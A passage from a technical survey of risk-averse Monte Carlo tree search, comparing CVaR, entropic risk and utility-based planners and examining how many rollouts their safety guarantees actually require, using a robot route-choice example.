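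The agent faces the same choice in both cases, so a planner that looks only at the current state can't find this policy. The agent also becomes less careful after bad luck, which is an uncomfortable property of static CVaR. If the planner replanned at the second step with q reset to 0.2, it would calculate the CVaR of the remaining risk as 0.5 and pay in both cases. The CVaR of the whole episode would then be 0.7 instead of 0.65.

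Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to handle this by adding the accumulated total to the state. Their method rests on another formula for CVaR, which for a loss Z reads

CVaR_q(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / q }

The best z is the loss at which the worst fraction begins. Once z is fixed, the planner minimises the average amount by which the total loss exceeds z, which is an ordinary expected-cost problem as long as the state includes the loss so far. In the example, the best z is 0.2. After a first loss, the average excess is 0.9 if the agent takes the risk and 1.0 if it pays. Without a first loss, it is 0.08 if the agent takes the risk and 0 if it pays. Minimising the average excess therefore gives the best policy, which is to take the risk after a first loss and pay otherwise.

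The planner has to repeat the calculation for different values of z. The accumulated total can also take any value, and Godbout and Durand report that researchers consider the method inefficient for this reason. The range of possible totals is less of a problem in a search tree that gives each history its own node, because the node already determines the total.

### A game against an adversary

The adversary from the definition of CVaR also gives a way to break static CVaR into steps. At q = 0.1, the adversary may multiply the probability of any complete history by up to 10. In the example with two losses, it can use the whole factor to make the first loss certain. The second loss keeps its probability of 0.1, so the expected total is 1.1. Dividing the factor between the steps doesn't raise this total. Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new factor of 10 at every step, so it can make both losses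 certain, which multiplies the probability of a double loss by 100.

Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to record how much of the factor is left. The state gains a number y, the current risk level, which starts at q. For returns without discounting, their recursion is

V(s,y) = max_a min_ξ Σ_s′ ξ(s′) · p(s′ | s,a) · [ r + V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) ]

Here r is the reward for the step and ξ(s′) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of next state s′. No factor may exceed 1/y, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. If the adversary doubles the probability of a transition, y also doubles along that transition, which halves the limit 1/y for the next step. Unlike an accumulated total, y always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover its range with a fixed set of values.

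Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a tree search for this game. The tree has three kinds of node in alternating layers. At the agent's nodes, the search picks the action with the highest average return plus an exploration bonus. At the adversary's nodes, it picks the set of factors ξ with the lowest average return minus a bonus, because the adversary tries to minimise the return. At the chance nodes, it draws the next state from the altered probabilities.

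The adversary has infinitely many choices, so the search adds candidates gradually. With the published settings, an adversary node has four candidates after 400 visits and five after about 1,000. The first is chosen at random, and to propose each later one, the program fits a statistical model to the returns of the existing candidates and looks for factors that might lower the return further. Until the search finds the most damaging factors, its estimate of the CVaR tends to be too optimistic.

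On the robot's shortcut at q = 0.01, the adversary causes a crash in about one simulated trip in five, so the search no longer depends on luck to sample one. But the program must know the transition probabilities to calculate which factors are allowed. If it had only observed frequencies and no rollout had crashed, its estimate of the crash probability would be zero, and the adversary could not raise it by multiplying.

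Rigter and colleagues designed the search for problems where the model is uncertain. Their example is an automated taxi that has no information about which roads are busy today and may also be delayed by chance at traffic lights. CVaR covers both kinds of uncertainty, because the adversary can divide its factor between them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's shortcut is icy, and the robot crashes on 2 per cent of icy trips and never otherwise. The overall crash probability is still 0.002. With a factor of 100, the adversary can use a factor of 10 to make ice certain and the remaining factor of 10 to raise the crash probability on ice to 0.2.

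Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this recursion can select the wrong policy, however finely the program divides the risk levels. The error arises when the recursion chooses the actions. It gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy, which they suspect is why earlier work missed the problem.

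For example, let q be 0.5, and let a coin toss decide whether an agent lands in state A or state B. In B it gains and loses nothing. In A it must either accept a loss of 2 or take a gamble that wins or loses 4 with equal probability. Both choices have a static CVaR of −2. If the agent accepts the loss, every episode in the worse half loses 2. If it gambles, half of the episodes in the worse half lose 4 and the others lose nothing.

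But the recursion gives −1.33, because it lets the agent choose its action in A after seeing how much of its factor the adversary has used. If the adversary makes A very likely, it has little of the factor left to raise the probability of the gamble's bad outcome, so the gamble is the better action. If it makes A less likely, the certain loss is better. The adversary does best by giving A a probability of 2/3, where both actions are worth −2 and the total is −1.33. Under static CVaR the agent cannot react this way, because its policy comes first and determines which outcomes form the worse half. If the agent could avoid the coin toss by accepting a loss of 1.5, it should do so, but an agent following the recursion would refuse.

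Hau and colleagues list the search by Rigter and colleagues among the methods that rely on the faulty step. Godbout and Durand found that when a policy's actions depend on the risk level, the recursion can overestimate the policy's CVaR but never underestimate it. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every initial q, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters. Bäuerle and Ott's method doesn't have this flaw.

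### Entropic risk, one step at a time

Entropic risk needs neither an accumulated total nor a risk level. For costs without discounting, its recursion is

V(s) = min_a (1/β) ln Σ_s′ p(s′ | s,a) · exp( β·[ c(s,a) + V(s′) ] )

The recursion is exact because the exponential of a sum is a product. Past costs multiply the value of every possible continuation by the same number, so they can't change which continuation is best. Santos and colleagues write that no other risk measure of the total cost allows such a recursion (the ordinary average is the limiting case as β approaches 0). Nested CVaR has a recursion only because it is defined by one.

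In the example with two losses, each step has an entropic risk of 0.55 at β = 5. The two steps together come to 1.1, about the same as the static CVaR, but the similarity disappears in longer episodes:

| Measure of the loss | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 1 |
| Static CVaR, q = 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Entropic risk, β = 5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Nested CVaR, q = 0.1 | 2 | 10 |

The entropic risk of independent steps adds up, so repeating a risky step many times does not lower the risk counted for each one. At β = 0.1 the robot takes the long route on all 100 crossings of the shift, as it does under nested CVaR. A designer who chooses β to match some worst fraction of outcomes in short episodes would have to choose it again for longer ones.

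Discounting can also make the robot change its plan. A cost h steps ahead is multiplied by γ^h, so the recursion must use β·γ^h instead of β at that depth. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, this is 0.036 at 20 steps, below the 0.042 at which the robot switches routes. A robot 20 steps from the crossing therefore plans to take the shortcut, but if it replans on arrival with β = 0.1, it takes the long route.

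The tree search by Santos and colleagues uses this measure with only a generative model. For each action it keeps the total costs x₁, x₂, … that its rollouts collected from that point on, and estimates the entropic risk as

ρ̂(s,a) = (1/β_h) ln( (1/N(s,a)) · Σ_t exp(β_h · x_t) )

where β_h is β·γ^h. At each node, the search takes the action with the lowest value of

ρ̂(s,a) − K · N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2)

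K is a constant. The paper's experiments use this version of the bonus, which replaces the logarithm in UCT with a root. As visits to a node increase from 400 to a million, √(ln N) grows from 2.4 to 3.7, while N^(1/4) grows from 4.5 to 32. The search therefore retries an action much sooner when one early crash has made it look bad.

Santos and colleagues note that the estimate is biased, although the bias vanishes as the number of samples grows. Its direction follows from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average:

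E[ρ̂] = (1/β) E[ ln(sample average) ] ≤ (1/β) ln E[sample average] = true entropic risk

The estimated risk is therefore too low on average, and for rare events the error can be large. With β = 0.1 and 400 rollouts over the shortcut, the estimate is −8 if none crashes, 32.3 if one does and 39.1 if two do. The expected estimate is 15.7, about half the true value of 30.1. CVaR estimates are much less biased. At q = 0.01 they average −11.96 over all searches, and the true value is −12.

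The bias harms decisions less than you would expect from these numbers. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the actions, so estimated entropic risk ranks them the same way as average exponential cost, and that average is unbiased if the samples are independent. The search also passes the original costs up the tree, not the estimates, so the bias doesn't build up from level to level. But the estimate is usually misleading as a measure of how dangerous the route is.

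### Any utility function

Minimising entropic risk is a special case of maximising expected utility. A utility function u assigns a value to every possible total return R, and the planner maximises the average of u(R). With u(R) = −exp(−βR), the action with the highest average utility also has the lowest entropic risk.

Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a search that accepts a utility function of any shape. It adds the reward the agent has already received to the future reward from each rollout, then applies the utility function to the total. It includes past reward because, under most utility functions, past reward affects which action is best. Their example is investment bankers before the 2008 crash, who had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their returns. After a loss,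 they could still earn the bonus only by making increasingly risky investments.

Each node stores multiple estimates of the average utility, not the distribution of returns that the algorithm's name suggests. After a rollout, the program tosses a coin for each estimate and includes the new result only if the coin lands heads. To choose an action during the search, it picks one estimate at random for each action and takes the action whose chosen estimate is highest. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which a program explores by acting on random draws that reflect its uncertainty. The estimates for a node differ when there is little data and move closer together as data accumulate, even if the returns remain widely spread, so all the caution comes from the utility function u.

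If one of 400 rollouts over the shortcut crashes, about half of the shortcut's estimates leave out that crash, so the search will often return to the shortcut. The program makes its final choice using the average over all the rollouts, so the crash counts in full.

Santos and colleagues argue that a later variant of this algorithm, published in 2023, is equivalent to standard MCTS on a modified problem, in which the state includes the accumulated reward and the agent's only reward is u(R), received at the end. Static CVaR almost fits this scheme, because for a fixed z the formula behind Bäuerle and Ott's method is the average of a function of the total reward. A designer could run the search for several values of z and keep the best result.

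The freedom to choose u is also the main difficulty, since few people can write down their own utility function. In one test, Hayes and colleagues use u(R) = 1 − e^(−R). With the robot's returns, this function would give a crash a utility of about −10^40. The robot would then take the long route to avoid a one in 10^42 chance of a crash.

### Searches that store outcomes

Two algorithms from 2026 do store a distribution for every action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, call them CATSO (categorical Thompson sampling with optimism) and PATSO (particle Thompson sampling with optimism). Both aim at nested CVaR:

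Q(s,a) = CVaR_q( r + γV(s′) ), V(s) = max_a Q(s,a)

CATSO divides the range of possible values into a fixed grid and counts how many results fall nearest to each grid point, starting every count at 1. Moving results to the nearest point can distort them if the grid is coarse. PATSO keeps a list of the values that have occurred, with a count for each. If the list exceeds a set length, PATSO merges the two closest values into their weighted average. This suits rare catastrophes, because a single crash at −92 is far from every other value and is therefore merged last.

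To choose an action during the search, both algorithms draw random probabilities for the stored values from a Dirichlet distribution. Such draws vary widely when the counts are small and stay close to the observed frequencies when they are large. The program computes the CVaR of the stored values under the drawn probabilities and adds a bonus of

C · N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2)

which has the same form as the one in the entropic search. Suppose PATSO has stored 399 safe trips over the shortcut and one crash, and q is 0.01. The crash then gets a probability of 0.0025 on average, for a CVaR of about −17. In 11 per cent of draws, however, its probability is below 0.0003, and the shortcut looks better than the long route even before the bonus.

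The distributions don't travel up the tree. For each state, the algorithms compute a single number, the average of the actions' CVaR scores weighted by visits:

V̂(s) = Σ_a ( N(s,a) / N(s) ) · ĈVaR_q(s,a)

The action above then stores r + γV̂(s′) as its new result. This saves much memory and computation, but exploratory visits to worse actions lower the state's value. If the long route has 300 visits and a score of 5, and the shortcut has 100 visits and a score of −12, the state's value is 0.75, although the robot can get 5 by taking the long route. The distortion shrinks as a larger share of visits goes to the best action. To choose its final move, the planner ignores the random draws and the bonus and takes the root action with the highest stored CVaR.

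### Maximising reward under a limit on the tail

A designer may want the highest average reward and need to limit tail risk only in safety costs. CVaR-MCTS, one of two algorithms in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, therefore maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of the total cost within a limit.

A limit on CVaR distinguishes cases that a limit on expected cost treats alike. At q = 0.01, a fixed cost of 0.2 on every trip has a CVaR of 0.2, while a loss of 100 with probability 0.002 has a CVaR of 20. If every crash has the same cost, however, the CVaR limit adds nothing to a chance constraint. When a crash costs 1 and has probability p below q, the CVaR is p/q, so a limit of 0.1 at q = 0.01 means a crash probability of at most 0.001. The method is more useful when some failures are much worse than others.

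During the search, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k_R·b − λ·( ĈVaR(s,a) + k_C·b − B ), where b = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) )

Here λ is the weight on tail cost, B is the remaining limit, and k_R and k_C are constants. λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds B and falls otherwise. The bonus b makes the reward of a rarely tried action look better and its cost look worse, whereas Threshold UCT makes both look better. CVaR-MCTS is therefore more cautious about unfamiliar actions, but if λ is high it may hardly explore them.

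One doubtful detail of these updates is that the paper describes updating λ with a CVaR estimate from a single rollout. The CVaR of a single number is that number, so the estimates for the shortcut would average 0.002, its expected cost, although its true CVaR is 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, λ would tend to fall even though the shortcut breaks the limit.

The other update subtracts the estimated CVaR from B, but the CVaRs of separate steps don't add up to the CVaR of the total loss. In the example with two losses, a limit of 1.1 on the static CVaR is just enough for both steps. Subtracting 1 for the first step leaves 0.1, and the second step needs 1, so the planner would enforce something closer to nested CVaR. The pseudocode also lists this subtraction among the steps after every rollout, which, taken literally, would use up the limit before the robot had moved.

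(Readers of the paper should also know that its introduction describes a smaller confidence level α as more cautious. By the paper's own formula, it is less cautious.)

The second algorithm, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the estimated distribution. It considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The highest CVaR among these distributions is at most

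ĈVaR(s,a) + L · ε₀ / √N(s)

and W-MCTS uses this value in place of the plain estimate. The constant ε₀ sets the initial distance, and L is the most that the CVaR can change per unit of distance. The margin halves each time the number of visits to the state quadruples.

For CVaR, L can be as large as 1/q, which is 100 at q = 0.01. If no rollout has crashed, the observed distribution is 0.002 away from the true one, because a probability of 0.002 has to move from a cost of 0 to a cost of 1. To cover this distance after 400 visits, ε₀ has to be 0.04. The margin is then 100 × 0.04/20 = 0.2, which equals the shortcut's true CVaR. But a designer who doesn't know the crash probability can't choose ε₀ this way. The paper suggests estimating ε₀ from past data, for example from the difference between simulated and real trips.

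### What the estimates show before the first crash

Suppose that 400 rollouts have taken the shortcut. The possible estimates are:

| Estimate for the shortcut | No crash | One crash | True value | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8 | 7.75 | 7.8 | 5 |
| CVaR of the return, q = 0.01 | 8 | −17 | −12 | 5 |
| Average utility, u(R) = −exp(−0.1R) | −0.45 | −25.2 | −20.2 | −0.61 |
| Entropic risk of the cost, β = 0.1 | −8 | 32.3 | 30.1 | −5 |
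| CVaR of the crash cost, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |

If no rollout has crashed, which happens in 45 per cent of searches, the shortcut looks as safe as the long route and earns more. A more cautious risk measure can't change this, even at q = 0.0001 or β = 10, because all 400 results are 8. After a single crash, the CVaR of the return, the utility and the entropic risk all favour the long route. With these settings, all three planners therefore behave like the earlier rule of rejecting the shortcut after any crash.

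A milder setting, q = 0.1, can lead to the opposite mistake. The shortcut's true CVaR is then 6, which makes it the better route, but two crashes in 400 rollouts lower the estimate to 3 and the planner rejects it. Two or more crashes occur in 19 per cent of searches.

The margin in W-MCTS doesn't help the robot choose between the routes. It depends on visits to the state, not the action, so both routes get the same 0.2. The margin can raise λ, but a higher λ doesn't favour either of two actions with the same estimated cost. The other penalty, k_C·b, does depend on the action, but it is larger for the route with fewer visits, so it counts against the long route if the search has mostly tried the shortcut.

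CATSO is a partial exception, because each grid point starts with a count of 1. Suppose the grid has 101 points, from −92 to 8. After 200 safe trips over the shortcut, the points below 8 still hold 100 of the 301 counts. The worst hundredth then consists entirely of outcomes that never occurred, and the CVaR is about −91. But the long route also has a CVaR of about −91 after 200 visits, so the estimates are too low for both routes and don't show which one is dangerous. At q = 0.01, the initial counts fill the whole tail until an action has had more than 9,500 visits. Trinh and colleagues also describe a grid that expands only when a result falls outside it, and such a grid may not extend down to −92 until a rollout has crashed.

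## Which guarantees hold for a finite number of rollouts?

A finite-sample guarantee bounds the error after a stated number of rollouts, whereas an asymptotic guarantee describes only the limit of infinitely many. Many results for tree search fall between the two, because they give the rate at which the error shrinks, such as C/√n after n rollouts, but don't specify the constant C. The robot's returns lie between −92 and 8, so no estimate can be off by more than 100. If C were 10,000, the bound would be useless until n exceeded 10,000.

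### Ordinary tree search

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of UCT picking a suboptimal action at the root goes to zero as the number of rollouts goes to infinity. Coquelin and Munos's example of a misleading path shows that this convergence guarantee can be of little use for a search with 400 rollouts.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), whom Trinh and colleagues credit with the breakthrough in finite-sample analysis, proved that the average error of the root value shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rollouts. The proof needs the larger exploration bonus, C · N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2), because an action's average drifts as the search revises later choices. The entropic search and CATSO also use this bonus. Santos and colleagues, who build on this analysis, assume only that the probability of a large error falls as a power of its size,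 much more slowly than it would for independent samples.

The n^(−1/2) rate does not contradict Coquelin and Munos. Suppose the right action looks worse than the alternative by C at every step of a path. With the larger bonus, the search gives the right action about √N of a node's N visits. A million rollouts at the root then become 1,000 visits one step down the path, 32 after two steps and 6 after three. The error eventually shrinks like n^(−1/2), but the constant in the bound has to be large enough to cover all the rollouts before that happens.

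### Threshold UCT: some number of rollouts is enough

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy keeps the expected cost within Δ, then for every ε > 0 there is an n such that Threshold UCT, with n rollouts per decision, has an expected cost of at most Δ + ε. They give no formula for n. The theorem also guarantees nothing about reward, so a planner that always took the long route would satisfy it.

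The proof starts from the limit, in which the search visits every history infinitely often. Some finite n therefore brings the estimated transition probabilities as close to the true ones as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired, and the rest of the proof depends on this.

Kurečka and colleagues then work backwards from the horizon. Under the estimated probabilities, the threshold update never allocates more budget on average than the planner has. If the estimates are nearly right, the same holds under the true probabilities up to a small error, and the proof divides the total allowed error equally among the T steps. Finally, if the estimates are good with probability 1 − ε/(2C), where C is the highest possible cost of an episode, the searches with bad estimates add at most ε/2 to the expected cost, and the searches with good estimates add at most another ε/2.

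The tolerance ε has to be small when crashes are rare. With the robot's limit of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.001 would let it take the shortcut every time. If ε is 0.0001, the proof requires the estimated crash probability to be within 0.00005 of the true value in all but one in 20,000 searches, which takes about 13 million rollouts over the shortcut. But with the planner's mixing formula, the robot's actual crash probability comes within 0.0001 of the limit after only about 5,000 rollouts over the shortcut.

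In larger problems, the planner runs too few rollouts to satisfy the first step of the proof. The large grid maps in the paper have about 10^17 states, and an episode has 200 steps. If all those states are reachable, visiting each one once would take at least 5 × 10^14 rollouts, but the planner ran about a thousand per decision. The proof also treats the stored Pareto curves as exact for the estimated probabilities. They are exact only when the tree reaches the horizon everywhere, because a new leaf holds just a rough estimate from the default policy and the optimistic point (0, 0).

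### CC-POMCP and RAMCP

Lee and colleagues' result on the best λ for CC-POMCP assumes exact values, so it does not bound the cost after a finite number of rollouts. Even with exact values, the planner's budget update can let the cost exceed its limit.

Chatterjee and colleagues' guarantee for RAMCP holds after any number of rollouts, because the planner calculates U, its upper bound on risk, from the true transition probabilities. With few rollouts, U may be close to 1, but it is still a valid bound. A planner with only a generative model cannot calculate U.

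### CVaR-MCTS: an explicit number

The most explicit theorem for a risk-constrained tree search is in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most ε. For K constraints on the CVaR of cost, the theorem requires every internal node of the tree to have at least

N = (4/q²) · ln(2K/δ) / ε²

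visits. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the worst 5 per cent of outcomes (q = 0.05), an error of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and one constraint, N is 1,600 × 3.69 × 100, or about 590,000 visits per node. In a tree with two branches per level and ten levels, the lowest level has 512 nodes, and a rollout passes through only one of them, so the search would need at least 300 million rollouts. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the theorem gives no information until the permitted error drops below 1, which takes about 5,900 visits per node at q = 0.05 and about 148,000 at q = 0.01.

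Far fewer rollouts are enough to reach the same conclusion if none of them fails. If 600 independent rollouts all have zero cost, the 3/p rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the probability of any cost is at most 0.005. At q = 0.05, the CVaR is then at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The theorem requires about a thousand times as many visits because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the costs and ignores how little they vary when nearly all are zero. The stated number of visits is also four times what the last inequality in the proof implies.

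The proof has a more serious problem with the range of the total cost. The theorem is about the sum of the costs over an episode of H steps, which can be as large as H. The proof replaces this sum with an average, which lies between 0 and 1, and then sets the number of samples equal to the number of steps, although the two are unrelated. In a 20-step episode, an error of 0.1 in the average cost per step is an error of 2 in the total cost. To reduce the error in the total to 0.1, N would have to be 400 times larger, or about 236 million. This correction is unnecessary if only the first failure in an episode has a cost, because the total then never exceeds 1.

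The proof also assumes that the N results at a node are independent draws from one distribution, which holds for new rollouts from a fixed policy but not for an adaptive search.

The theorem's other condition is that the estimated CVaR must already be within the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find a policy that meets this condition, even if one exists.

Two further theorems in the paper concern the search itself. Under one of them, the error in λ, the weight on tail cost, shrinks as 1/√t after t updates. The constant in this rate depends on the choice of units, the same dependence that can slow CC-POMCP. With a CVaR limit of 0.1 at q = 0.01, the robot's λ has to climb from 0 to 15. With steps of 1/t, this takes about 10^65 updates, even if the planner uses the exact CVaR. Measuring reward in units of 100 would reduce this to two updates.

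The remaining theorem bounds regret over T rollouts by c · √(T ln T). Regret is the total difference between the reward of the best policy within the limit and the reward of the rollouts. In the proof, c depends on a sum of 1/gap² over all inferior actions in the tree, where an action's gap is how much worse it is than the best one. An action with a gap of 0.03 adds about 1,100 to this sum. A search can also have low regret and still break the limit. The best policy within the robot's limit earns 6.5, while always taking the shortcut would break the limit and earn 8, a regret of −1.5 per rollout.

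### W-MCTS: how large a margin has to be

W-MCTS adds a margin to the estimated CVaR to cover every cost distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves.

Suppose every simulated trip over the shortcut was safe, so the observed loss is always 0, but in the true distribution a loss of 100 has probability 0.002. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving a probability of 0.002 over a distance of 100, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.2. A margin of 0.05 is too small to include the true distribution. It would cover a loss of 100 only if the probability of that loss were at most 0.0005.

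The theorem for W-MCTS assumes costs between 0 and 1. On that scale a crash has cost 1, the true distribution is 0.002 away, and the margin of 0.05 becomes 0.0005. A margin of 0.05 on the new scale would easily cover the crash, but it would also make every action look at least as bad as a certain crash, so none could meet a limit below 1. This is because the planner multiplies the margin by 1/q before adding it to the estimate, and at q = 0.05 this adds 20 × 0.05 = 1.

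The distance that the planner uses after N visits is ε₀/√N. If the estimate plus the resulting margin is within the limit, the theorem states that the true CVaR is within the limit with probability at least

1 − 2/N² − 2·exp(−2ε₀²)

For 95 per cent confidence, ε₀ must be about 1.36. At q = 0.05, the margin after 400 visits is then 1.36, which is more than the highest possible cost. It takes about 74,000 visits to fall to 0.1. With ε₀ = 0.04, which is just enough to cover the robot's crash after 400 visits, the formula gives a confidence level of −0.99. The theorem then guarantees nothing, because a probability cannot be negative.

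One of the lemmas behind the theorem is false. It bounds the error in the estimated CVaR equally for every q, and for 400 samples it puts the error at no more than 0.173 with probability above 0.9999. But at q = 0.01 the shortcut's CVaR is 0.2, and in the 45 per cent of searches that have no crash the estimate is 0, an error of 0.2. The theorem doesn't need this lemma, because the same result follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on the gap between an observed distribution and the true one, provided the samples are independent and the total cost lies between 0 and 1.

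### CATSO and PATSO: the least likely transition

Trinh and colleagues prove that, for both of their planners, the average error of the root value relative to the true nested CVaR is at most C′/√n. They assume bounded rewards, finitely many next states for each action, a single best action at every node, and a default policy whose estimates improve at the same rate. The result applies to CATSO with a grid chosen before the search and to PATSO with no cap on the number of stored values. A cap or a coarse grid adds error.

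The theorem bounds the error of the estimated root value, not the quality of the chosen action. Trinh and colleagues call the gap between the true and estimated root values "simple regret", a term that usually means the loss from executing the recommended action. For the robot with q = 0.01, the true root value is 5, which the long route achieves. If no crash occurs during the search and the estimated root value ends near 8, the error is only about 3, but the robot takes a route with a true CVaR of −12.

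The constant C′ depends on how likely each next state is. If an action leads to state m with probability p_m, then n visits to the action produce about n·p_m visits to that state. The error in the state's value is therefore larger by a factor of 1/√p_m. In the average error, however, the state has a weight of only p_m, which leaves √p_m. Trinh and colleagues obtain the following constant for the action's CVaR in CATSO:

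(1/q) · ( γ · C_next · Σ √p_m + C₀ · R )

C_next is the constant one level further down, C₀ is a universal constant and R is the largest possible return. For the shortcut, Σ √p_m is 0.999 + 0.045 = 1.04, so the rare crash hardly affects the average error.

The factor 1/q matters much more because it multiplies the constant at every level. At q = 0.01, four levels multiply the constant by 10^8, and n would have to grow by a factor of 10^16 to compensate. Part of the increase in the constant comes from the target, nested CVaR, which also compounds from step to step.

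A bound on the average error also doesn't show how often an estimate is badly wrong, which matters more for safety. For this, Trinh and colleagues prove a bound of the form

P(error > x) ≤ c / (n·x²)

The rare transition does matter here, because the constant c includes both 1/p_min, where p_min is the probability of the least likely next state, and the constant of each next state multiplied by 8γ²/(q²·p_m). For a next state with p_m = 0.002, q = 0.01 and γ close to 1, that factor is about 40 million per level.

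The same proof works only if every next state receives at least half of its expected visits. For the crash, the proof's bound on the probability of receiving fewer drops to 5 per cent only after about 15,000 visits to the shortcut, ten times as many as it takes to see one crash with 95 per cent probability. Trinh and colleagues also point out that their basic result on stored distributions applies to a number of visits fixed in advance. Extending it to the visit counts of an adaptive search takes a separate argument.

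For a grid with spacing d, the general bound on the extra error in the CVaR is of order d/q. If d = 1 and q = 0.01, rounding moves each outcome by at most 0.5, and the bound is 0.5/0.01 = 50. But the actual error from a single rounding is at most 0.5, because CVaR cannot change by more than the largest change in any outcome.

### Entropic search: an exponential constant

Santos and colleagues prove that the entropic risk estimated at the root converges to the optimum, and that the probability of a large error falls as a power of its size. For a single decision node with costs between −R and R, the average error is of order

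exp(2βR) / √n

As β approaches 0, the exponential factor approaches 1, which recovers the rate of Shah, Xie and Xu. At β = 0.1 and R = 100, the factor is e^20, or about 5 × 10^8. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, offsetting this factor would take about 2 × 10^17 times as many rollouts. At β = 0.01 and the same R, the factor is 7.4, requiring 55 times as many rollouts.

A designer can reduce the factor by subtracting a constant from every cost. This lowers the entropic risk by the same constant, so it doesn't change any decision. The robot's costs run from −8 to 92, so subtracting 42 puts them between −50 and 50, and at β = 0.1 the factor falls to about 22,000.

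The bound covers the worst distribution in that range, and the robot's cost distribution is much easier to estimate from rollouts. The error in the entropic risk depends on how accurately the rollouts estimate the average of exp(βZ), where Z is the cost. For the shortcut, about 48,000 rollouts reduce the typical error in this average to 10 per cent, which changes the entropic risk by about 1.

The theorem for a whole tree also has a demanding condition on ξ, the power at which the probability of a large error falls. At the best convergence rate, a power of ξ at one level becomes ξ/4 − 1 at the level above, and the power at the first level below the root must exceed 8. It must therefore exceed 36 at the second level, 148 at the third and about 2.4 million at the tenth. Santos and colleagues don't consider this restrictive, because independent results at the leaves satisfy the condition for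 any power. But a higher power requires a larger constant in the error bound, and this constant also determines the exploration bonus.

The theory requires that constant to be greater than 1, which makes the bonus coefficient greater than 1 too. Santos and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.3 in their main experiments, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover the search they ran.

### Meeting a limit approximately or exactly

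Threshold UCT's theorem and the one for CVaR-MCTS both allow the planner to exceed the limit by ε. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how much harder it is to meet the limit exactly. They study algorithms that compute a policy for every state from calls to a generative model. With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, and leaving out logarithms, the number of calls is of order

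S·A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

if the policy may exceed the limit by ε, and

S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε² · ζ²)

if it may not. In both cases the policy's reward is within ε of the best possible. The first number is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so a constraint that allows small violations adds almost nothing to the difficulty.

The slack ζ is the limit minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. To be sure of meeting the limit exactly, a planner has to aim below it by more than its estimation error, which is impossible without slack.

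Suppose the robot's safest route crashes with probability 0.0009 and the limit is 0.001, which leaves a slack of 0.0001. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the route meets the limit, the planner needs about 240,000 rollouts. If the crash probability is 0.00099, the slack is ten times smaller and the planner needs about 27 million. If it is exactly 0.001, the route meets the limit, but no finite number of rollouts can show it. If the operator accepts any crash probability up to 0.0015, about 11,000 rollouts are enough to show that the route is acceptable in all three cases.

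Slack can also affect how much reward the robot gives up. Vaswani and colleagues' bound has to cover problems in which tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of reward, and that loss can be larger when there is less slack. The planner must then keep its safety margin very small, which takes more accurate estimates. If 1/(1 − γ) is 20 and ζ is 0.001, meeting the limit exactly takes 400 million times as many calls as meeting it approximately.

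Both numbers also grow in proportion to the number of states, so they are useless for a map with 10^17 states. Tree search avoids this dependence by planning only for the current state, but it then has to control its error in every part of the tree that the robot might reach.

### A guarantee about the simulator

All of these theorems are about the planner's model. Suppose the shortcut's crashes happen only on ice, and the simulator doesn't include ice. With more rollouts, the estimated crash probability stays at zero and the confidence bound around it shrinks. The planner then takes the shortcut every time, at twice the permitted risk, even though all the conditions on its rollouts hold.

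Small errors add up over an episode. If the simulator underestimates the crash probability by 0.00005 at each of 20 steps, the total error can reach 0.001, the robot's whole limit. Only real experience can reveal such an error. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 60,000 real steps without a crash to show that the probability per step is no more than 0.00005.

W-MCTS is meant to allow for errors in the model, but the planner divides ε₀ by the square root of the number of simulated visits. Even if the designer sets ε₀ from real trips, only a hundredth of it is left after 10,000 visits, while the simulator's error is unchanged. A margin for model error would have to stay constant. At q = 0.01, a constant distance of 0.001 adds 0.1 to every estimate, which uses up the robot's entire CVaR limit.

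The guarantees in the table therefore apply to the real robot only as far as its model is accurate.

| Planner or method | What the theorem bounds | Number of rollouts | Main conditions and hidden constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | Probability of a suboptimal action goes to 0 | None given | Nested exponentials in the worst case |
| Shah, Xie and Xu's search | Average error of the root value, C/√n | None given | C depends on the tree |
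| Threshold UCT | Expected cost at most Δ + ε | "Some n" | Accurate estimates for every history |
| CC-POMCP | Best reward within the budget, at the right λ | Infinitely many | Exact values; budget update can still fail |
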